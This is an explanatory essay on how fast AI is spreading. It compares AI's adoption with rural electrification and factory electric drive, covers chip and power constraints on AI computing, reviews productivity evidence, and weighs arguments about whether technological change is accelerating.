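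This head start doesn't reach the 2.2 billion people who, by the ITU's estimate, were still offline in 2025. It also covers only the user's end, because the computing happens in data centres full of specialised chips, and heavier use requires more of them.

### Farms, phone lines and broadband

Electricity had no such head start. Before a farmer could switch on a lamp, someone had to run a line to the farm and wire the house. In 1930 most American city homes had power from a utility, but only about one farm in ten did, and that share had barely risen by 1935. Power companies often asked around $2,000 per mile of line, and a mile might have only three or four customers.

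In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money at low interest, mostly to farmers' cooperatives, to build their own power lines. Simpler, standardised designs brought the cost below $1,000 a mile. The agency also financed wiring and appliances. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and over three quarters by 1950. That is a logistic slope of about 0.22 a year, compared with 0.14 for all American households in the 1920s. Many farmers had evidently been waiting for a line they could afford, though rising farm incomes in the 1940s also helped.

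The early internet falls between electricity and AI in how much it could reuse. It ran over telephone lines that nearly every American home already had, so a household needed only a computer and a modem. But the lines were too slow for much beyond text and small pictures. In 2000, Pew found that 34% of American adults had dial-up at home and 3% had broadband. Good video became practical only after cable and phone companies upgraded their networks, and about half of adults had broadband by 2007. AI seems to be following a similar path, in that existing infrastructure can support light use but heavy use depends on new construction.

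### Chips, buildings and power

| What has to be in place | Typical lead time | Is it holding AI back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory factories | 3 to 4 years | Yes, especially memory |
| Data centre buildings | Under 2 years, even for the largest | Not by themselves |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years | In crowded areas |
| New transmission lines | 4 to 8 years | In crowded areas |
| Large transformers | About 2.5 years | For firms that didn't order early |
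| Large gas turbines | 3 years or more | For firms that didn't order early |
| Cooling | Fitted during construction | Rarely |
| Local permission | Months to years | For particular sites |
| Finance | Months | Not yet |

Chips are probably the tightest limit worldwide. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the company planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026 and customers were still asking for more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies the bottleneck on production as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. Ordinary computer memory has become scarce too. The blogger Alderson notes that the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects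 relief when many new factories open in 2028.

Even so, chip output is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, in Nvidia's case by splitting its revenue between chip generations. To add up different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter, measured this way, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

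Data centres go up quickly by comparison. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks construction using satellite images and permits, and finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. As of September 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts, as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes use.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, which suggests that computing per watt grows about 40% a year. Large sites matter most for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computation used to train notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because of larger supercomputers.

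The next record may take longer. Epoch AI (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site sets a record before then, that would be a doubling time of about 11 months.

Power equipment and grid connections have some of the longest waits. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It warns that delays could affect about a fifth of planned data centres. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Virginia, warned in 2024 that big new sites might wait seven years for a grid connection.

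Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI was able to open its first Colossus data center in 2024 after a few months' work, partly because it used a vacant appliance factory and brought in mobile gas turbines. The turbines led to a long dispute over permits and air pollution. Large permanent turbines are harder to get, because manufacturers have years of orders to fill.

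The IEA estimated that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity use, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, or just under 3%. That is about 15% growth a year, far slower than the growth in AI chips. Most of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to computing other than AI, and newer chips do more computation per watt.

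The IEA's projection for 2030 may still be too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold by around the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts. If AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year and chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, power demand would grow about 1.8-fold a year, and after four years AI chips alone would draw over 100 gigawatts. Running non-stop, they would use roughly as much electricity as the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. So either data centres will use more than the IEA projected or the growth in chips will have to slow.

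Cooling uses about 7% of the electricity in the most efficient large data centres and over 30% in some smaller ones, by the IEA's figures. It rarely delays a project by itself, but the water it uses can turn local residents against a project. Such opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks it.

Companies have so far been able to fund their spending on AI. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would rely more on savings or borrowing. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless judged that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with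 $433 million in all of 2023.

### How far the same chips stretch

An agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses far more computing than a short chat. At each step the model reads its input, then writes a reply one token at a time. Reading mainly uses the chips' arithmetic, while writing mainly uses memory bandwidth, because the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers that define it) from memory for every new token. One fetch can serve many users at once, which reduces the memory bandwidth needed per user.

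Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. Suppose a rack serves B users at once, each with an 8,000-token input and a 1,000-token reply. In the basic version of the calculation, the time in milliseconds to complete all the requests is

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

The first term is the time for arithmetic. The second is the time for moving data, including 869 milliseconds to fetch the weights about 1,000 times. The chips can do both jobs at once, so the slower one determines the total time. With 100 users, the rack takes 0.92 seconds and generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it takes 1.3 seconds and generates about 667,000. Adding users beyond that point only makes everyone wait longer. With 25,000-token inputs, the rack reaches that point at about 130 users.

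The researchers then added a common technique for speeding up text generation and adjusted the estimates to match 111 real test runs, in which chips fell well short of their advertised speeds. They applied the adjusted estimates to all 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips of two types sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column below divides the total by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed they assumed users would accept.

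| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Most users at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

An ordinary chat belongs in the first row or uses even less capacity. An agent well into a large programming job might belong in the last row, where each request takes as much capacity as 40 in the first. If one request in 20 moves from the first row to the last, the average request takes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40, or 2.95 times as much capacity as before. The same chips can then handle only about a third as many requests, even with no new users.

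The real drop is probably smaller, because most of an agent's input repeats what the model read at the previous step, and providers can store the results instead of recomputing them. But the research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so providers have to move some of the stored results to slower memory.

Newer chips are better suited to running agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index based on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch AI expects growth in this capacity to slow.

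### Will physical limits slow AI's spread?

Demand for AI appears to be growing faster than the computing capacity to meet it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, at Google and across the industry, has recently grown about tenfold. If that continues, the price of using large models should rise. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

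Sustaining the growth in supply is also expensive. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would therefore have to rise by about 68% a year. After three years it would reach $4.7 trillion a year, or about 4% of the world's current economic output. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses whether AI investment on this scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries.

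People who expect efficiency gains to keep up with demand point out that the supply of chips can meet tenfold growth in demand without growing tenfold, if software cuts the computing each task needs to about a third every year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. Part of that fall comes from better chips, which the 3.4-fold figure already includes. Lower prices also encourage people to use more AI, and they do little for someone who always wants the newest model.

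There could even be more computing power than customers will pay for. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. If only a fifth of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But at their recent growth rate, leading AI developers would be earning only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The limit would then be a shortage of customers, and some of the chips might sit idle.

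The comparison with electricity is weak for light use of AI. A farm without a line got no power from the grid, whereas a shortage of chips usually means tighter quotas, slower replies or a smaller model. By Epoch AI's figures, the Blackwell chips in the table could give everyone on earth about 200 replies a day to 8,000-token inputs, but only about five to 128,000-token inputs. A single programming job can take an agent a hundred steps or more.

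Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop more people from using AI, but they could restrict how much people use the best agents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. People elsewhere can use those chips over the internet, but in a shortage they would have to compete for them with American companies that can pay more.

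## Why use comes before reorganised work

Even when a technology is cheap and easy to get, businesses can take decades to rearrange their work around it. The standard example is the American factory's switch from steam to electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric power. Electric lamps had been on sale for about 20 years by then, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

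### From one engine to hundreds of motors

Much of David's evidence came from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

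Factories began using electric motors in about 1883. Most owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so in some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, which gave each workshop its own motor and a short shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so factories saved less than 1% of the total.

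The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order the work was done. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and better lighting. Manufacturers reported that output rose by 20% to 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

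Unit drive became the usual method only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened. It needed several times as much motor capacity as group drive, and toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor. Power companies also had to make electricity cheap and widely available. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked, and one shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old shafts until 1962. Some power companies tried to speed up the change, including Detroit Edison, which in 1905 began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering work for free.

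| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share of factory power doubled between 1909 and 1919, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.1% a year. Over the next decade, output per hour grew by 5.6% a year, and factories made 64% more goods with 5% fewer hours of work.

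*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) also dates the surge to the years after the First World War and attributes it to factories designed around electricity. But the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Nobody collected figures on how many factories used unit drive, so Devine had to infer its spread from engineering debates, machine designs and the growth of power companies. Assembly lines were also spreading in the 1920s, and limits on immigration made labour scarcer. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou later compared manufacturing in five countries and found no general productivity boost from electrification. Reorganisation probably mattered in America, but the 40-year delay is a poor basis for predicting how long AI will take.

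### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work can lower measured productivity, or output per hour worked, before raising it above its starting point. Statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, which is part of national output, but they generally count only the cost of the time staff spend learning to use the machine or redesigning their work around it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve.

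Suppose an insurance firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of services a year. In year 1, ten of them stop handling claims and work out how the firm should use AI. In year 2, five still do this, while the other 95 produce $108,000 each. By year 3 the redesign is finished and all 100 produce $115,000. The last column of the table values the redesign work at what those workers would otherwise have produced.

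| Year | Workers on redesign | Services produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 5 | $10.26 million | $102,600 | $108,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although everyone is working as productively as before. It then rises by 28% in two years, almost twice the real gain of 15%. The official figures therefore understate growth at first and overstate it later. In their 2021 paper, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would raise the level of American productivity in 2017 by 15.9%. (They used a broader measure than output per hour, which also takes account of capital.)

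Weak figures for AI could reflect the J-curve, or they could mean that the technology doesn't help much. The J-curve explanation is more convincing where there is direct evidence that firms are retraining staff and changing how they work.

### "Normal technology" and its critics

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same slow path as electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and the spread of those products. For instance, researchers invent a language model, a company builds it into a code editor, and people start using the editor to make their own simple apps. In a legal example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the last stage is persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt a research tool.

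Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of the last stage depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Workers have to learn what the tool gets wrong, and firms have to change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model removes only some of these delays. High adoption rates are consistent with this argument, since only about a quarter of American users of generative AI use it daily, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

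One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The history of electrification supports part of this objection, since the 1920s would have been hard to predict from the figures up to 1919.

Critics can also point out that AI can help install itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI model can write the code that connects a firm's databases, draft new procedures and teach the staff. The best evidence that this happens comes from Anthropic, where METR found that model improvement had sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. But its estimate of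 the speed-up falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic is also about the easiest place to install AI, because its staff build the product and can check much of their work by computer. At a hospital or an insurer, AI can draft a new procedure in minutes, but managers, staff and sometimes regulators still have to agree to it.

The most serious challenge to the comparison with electricity is that AI agents might not need a redesigned workplace. An agent can use the email, files and software that an employee already uses. If it can do a job from start to finish, a firm can hand over the work without changing anything else.

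### Can agents skip the reorganisation?

So far, agents seem to need a lot of human checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Work below that standard can still save time, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes.

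Chen and Stratton (2026) found that checking can then become the bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, they used records from 718 firms that make software to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of finished pieces of work showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

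Reviews took longer after programmers started using agents, and more of the changes needed revision. If a firm's reviewers can check 100 changes a week, it gains nothing when programmers submit 123. To benefit from the extra changes, it has to find more reviewers, use AI for some reviews or decide which changes don't need review. This looks a lot like factories using electric motors to turn their old shafts, although software firms can presumably rearrange their work faster than a factory could.

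Trials with individual programmers have given mixed results. In the first half of 2025, METR gave 16 experienced developers tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them faster. In a second trial, which began that August, AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the first trial and 4% for 47 new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no effect (METR, 2026).

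METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Newer models probably help more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The two models came out four months apart. But the task had a clear numerical goal, unlike much office work, and nobody attempted it without AI.

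Workers report much larger gains than the trials showed. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Typical estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed it.

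Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and judged that both had exaggerated.

### Pay, jobs and national productivity

Payroll records avoid the problem of self-reports. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect early, such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these had changed for chatbot users and non-users since before ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, two years after the release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours, and the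 data rule out average effects larger than 2%.

Even so, some users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, which is the kind of hidden investment that the J-curve requires. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for their job. The figure was 93% where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, and 19% of these workers said they saved more than an hour a day. This difference in use suggests that employers' choices matter as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

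AI may have been useful even though it had no measurable effect on pay. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of 3%. If employers had passed on a third of that as higher pay, pay would have risen by 1%, which is too small an effect for the later study to rule out. The records also stop before agents came into wide use.

The most worrying employment figures concern young Americans. Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. That counts against the idea that chatbots were already replacing young staff there. It doesn't settle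 whether they were doing so in the US, and firms that hadn't yet adopted AI may have cut hiring because they expected to need fewer juniors. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment at software firms, though their estimate for engineers is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

American productivity shows no clear AI boom yet. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March the bureau had put average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2% a year. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but the newer period began three years before ChatGPT was released.

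Productivity growth can look stronger in a single quarter than over a longer period. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the quarter's growth as an annual rate, which was only 0.3% in manufacturing. A year earlier, the rate for the whole business sector was 5.2%, but the average over the next four quarters was far lower.

These figures are so erratic that a modest effect from AI could easily go unnoticed. About 45% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs. If each saved 3% of their time, as in Denmark, and turned it all into extra output, national productivity would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the years since ChatGPT came out, that is roughly 0.4 percentage points a year.

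A large effect would be much easier to detect. If AI made all those workers 1.4 times as productive, the low end of the answers in METR's survey, national productivity would be 18% higher. It has grown 2.2% a year since ChatGPT's release, or only about 8% in total, from all causes. The J-curve could explain part of the gap, but in the insurance example, lowering measured productivity by 10% required a tenth of the staff to work full-time on redesign.

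## Whether technological change as a whole is speeding up

Some people see AI as the latest stage of a centuries-long speed-up, while others see it as a break from progress that has been steady or even slowing. Good data support both views, depending on the measure. New technologies reach most countries far sooner than they did in the 1800s. But American productivity grows no faster than it did a century ago, and each gain takes more research work.

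### Shorter waits for new technologies

The best evidence of acceleration comes from adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Comin and Hobijn found an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries, but the lag was much shorter for newer technologies. In the 2008 version of the study, they estimated that technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

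Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so the researchers inferred the date from the shape of its growth curve. Use rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. For merchant steamships, first patented in the United States in 1788, this method dates their arrival to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. But for almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, it gave an arrival date more than ten years before the invention, and the researchers dropped them.

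The data also end in 2003, which exaggerates the trend. The study dates the internet to 1983, so no country could show a lag of more than 20 years for it. The cutoff affects technologies invented before 1950 much less, but their lags shrank at nearly the same pace.

*How do new technologies diffuse* extends the record to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. The lag was two years for 4G mobile networks and seven for 3G, but 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Some of this contrast comes from the study's definitions. It counts 3G and 4G as separate inventions, although they are new generations of one technology, and dates the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on sale around 1900.

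The fitted trend in that study is

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

This gives a rough idea of when AI should have arrived. In the table, AI's arrival is ChatGPT's launch in 2022, when people in most countries could start using it.

| Start date for AI | Lag expected from the trend | Years until ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 17 years | 66 |
| 2012, deep learning | 9 years | 10 |
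| 2017, transformer | 9 years | 5 |

AI arrived about when the trend would predict if the count starts with deep learning, early if it starts with the transformer, and extremely late if it starts with the Dartmouth workshop.

### Faster arrival, unequal use

A technology can reach a country without many people there using it much. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated arrival from intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of use over time, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world, after adjusting for national income. Their fitted trends give these figures:

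| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The gap in arrival times shrank from 42 years to about three, while the gap in use widened. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the two trends account for about 75% of this increase, and that late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and light use in the twentieth. So technology can spread across the world ever faster without poorer countries catching up in income.

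Other measures show a smaller gap in use. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, looked mainly at use per person and found that poorer countries had largely caught up in consumer technologies but only partly in production technologies. The WIPO study even puts the intensity of 4G use in poorer countries at 135% of the level in advanced economies, but its data count everyone within reach of a 4G signal, including people who don't own a phone.

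AI may follow the same pattern. A free chatbot can reach almost every country at once, but firms in poorer countries may struggle to pay for agents that use a lot of computing power.

### Milestones and very long-run growth

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest case for general acceleration. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress is exponential. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity. One of his best-known charts plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer, with shorter and shorter gaps between them.

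The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled the data for that chart, objected to how Kurzweil used them. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis explains that two of his 14 lists of milestones were not independent of the others. One had come without dates, so he added them himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, an average of 13 of the others, and presented all 15 as independent. Any such list also tends to get denser towards the present, because people remember recent events in more detail. For example, a historian in the year 3000 might not list the telephone and the internet separately.

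Modis also argued that all natural growth eventually levels off in an S-curve. That may be true, but it is hard to predict when growth will level off. In 2006 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than 32-fold before reaching its limit. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 47 times as many as Intel's largest processor in 2006.

Economic output is a less subjective measure than milestones. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes, each over a hundred times faster than the one before. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. If the pattern continued, the next mode would have a doubling time measured in days.

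David Roodman, a researcher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve instead. In a simplified version of his 2020 model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and output becomes infinite on a finite date. With a B of 0.5, an economy now growing at 3% a year would reach that point in 1 / (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Roodman's central estimate for the date was 2047. Since output can't become infinite, he took the infinity as a sign that growth is unstable.

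Neither model fits the period since 1960 well. The world economy grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, a rate that would double it in 14 years, and has grown by about 3% a year since 2010. It has never come close to Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time, and Roodman found that growth since about 1970 was slower than his model predicted. The figures for early history are also very rough, because economists mostly get them by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at average income.

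An older forecast shows how such a trend can break. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked later that decade at about 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which led to more food and then more people. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. Some people who expect AI to cause explosive growth think AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy can always build more computers.

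### Productivity and the effort behind it

The economist Robert Gordon argues that American progress peaked decades ago. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculates that output per hour grew by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at 2.8% and in 44 years at 1.6%. Growth has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, still well below the 1920 to 1970 rate.

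Gordon's explanation is that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century changed almost every part of life, and could do so only once. Electric light, running water, the car and the telephone transformed the American home between 1870 and 1940. Computers have mostly changed entertainment, communication and how people handle information.

Critics reply that official statistics miss free services such as online search and maps. But the statistics also missed much of the value of clean water and antibiotics, so this doesn't show that progress has sped up. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that the productivity slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output by 2015, far more than most estimates of the internet's uncounted benefits.

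Steady improvement in a single technology can also require more and more effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = yearly growth / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law. A doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year (ln 2 / 2). They estimated the number of researchers by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. This number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate stayed at 35%. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. They found similar declines in farming and medicine, and in the American economy as a whole.

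Bloom and colleagues' result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the 2,300 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor added 2,300, whereas doubling the number on a 2014 chip added billions. Each researcher achieved far more in 2014 if progress is measured by the number of transistors added. They use percentages because economists measure growth in living standards that way.

Rapid progress in AI has also required fast-growing effort, including training computation that has grown roughly fourfold a year. If that growth slowed, AI would probably improve more slowly.

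### The dispute over disruptive research

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in the content of research itself. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they scored 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. If later researchers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on, the paper has probably replaced that work. The score is

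disruptiveness = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b is the number that cite both it and its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. Suppose these numbers are six, two and two. The score is then (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Average disruptiveness scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and scores for patents fell similarly between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed roughly constant. The average therefore seems to have fallen because the amount of less disruptive work grew, which is consistent with a steady flow of breakthroughs.

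Even the fall in the average is disputed. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1, because b and c are both zero. Many of these papers did have references that the database had failed to record, especially older papers. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains without those papers. Reference lists have also grown longer, which tends to lower scores because later papers are more likely to cite something on a long list. I wouldn't treat the original figures as strong evidence either way.

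### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, starting soon after it matches human researchers. They accept that ideas are getting harder to find, and build this into their forecast:

growth in technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68%. Dividing by A^2.4 reflects that advances get harder as technology improves. Research effort now grows by about 4% a year, which implies long-run technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

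For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort would first have to rise 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to sustain that pace as ideas got harder to find. After a decade, effort would be about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 1.4^10). In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their formula, this would bring more than 300 years of progress.

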